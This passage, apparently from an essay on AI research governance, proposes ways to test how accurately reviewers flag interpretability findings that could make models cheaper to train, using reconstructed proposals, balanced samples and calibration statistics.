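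The outcome of one paper cannot show which reviewer's estimate was better. Among 100 similar papers, about two should prove harmful if the 2% estimates are accurate, and about ten if the 10% estimates are.

### How to measure reviewers' accuracy

To test reviewers properly, organisers need many findings whose effects they know but the reviewers do not. This is easier in interpretability than in biology, because engineers can often safely measure whether a finding makes a model cheaper to train or run.

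The organisers could start with 300 findings from papers that are a few years old, along with unpublished results from companies willing to share them. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed how to turn finished papers back into proposals, reconstructing 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelling them with the original reviewers' soundness scores. To test how well reviewers judge danger, the organisers could show some of them only the proposal and others the full paper. Comparing the two groups would show how much accuracy a board loses by reviewing work before it begins. The organisers should leave out famous papers, including the one on induction heads, because reviewers would recognise them.

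A separate team of engineers and AI agents should get a fixed amount of time and computing power to turn each finding into a more efficient model, since labels based on other people's opinions would again measure only agreement. A finding would count as dangerous if it met the sample trigger, for example by cutting computation by at least 10%. If the team failed, that would not prove the finding was harmless, so the team should also check whether later models used it.

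If only five papers in 1,000 are dangerous, a random sample of 300 would contain one or two, too few to measure how often reviewers miss them. The organisers would need to select about 60 dangerous findings and 240 harmless ones, then apply the measured error rates to a realistic mixture. Reviewers should not know the proportions, since they might flag more papers if they expected many to be dangerous. Finding 60 may be difficult because there are few clear cases of spillover. The organisers could fill the gap with results from efficiency research, but reviewers might find these easier to spot than an accidental discovery in a safety paper.

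Each reviewer would estimate the probability that a finding is dangerous, first alone and then after discussion. The organisers could then compare engineers with interpretability researchers, and both with AI models. They could also check whether about one in ten of the findings rated 10% likely to be dangerous actually were, after adjusting for the unusual mixture of findings. If reviewers caught 60% of the 60 dangerous findings, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the middle row of the screening table from the other two. A false-alarm rate of 5% would have a margin of about three points.

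The test material would be sensitive because it would include working methods for making models cheaper. The organisers could publish the error rates but share the findings only with vetted researchers, much as Baig and colleagues give safety researchers access to TASTE on request.

A board could also keep testing itself after it opened by having engineers try to exploit a random sample of the papers it approved, but the sample would have to be large. In the screening example, reviewers approve about 950 papers, two of them dangerous. A sample of 20 would have only a 4% chance of including at least one of the two, and the board would need to test nearly half of all approved papers to raise that chance to 70%. AI agents could make that many tests practical, but each successful test would produce another method that the board had to keep secret.
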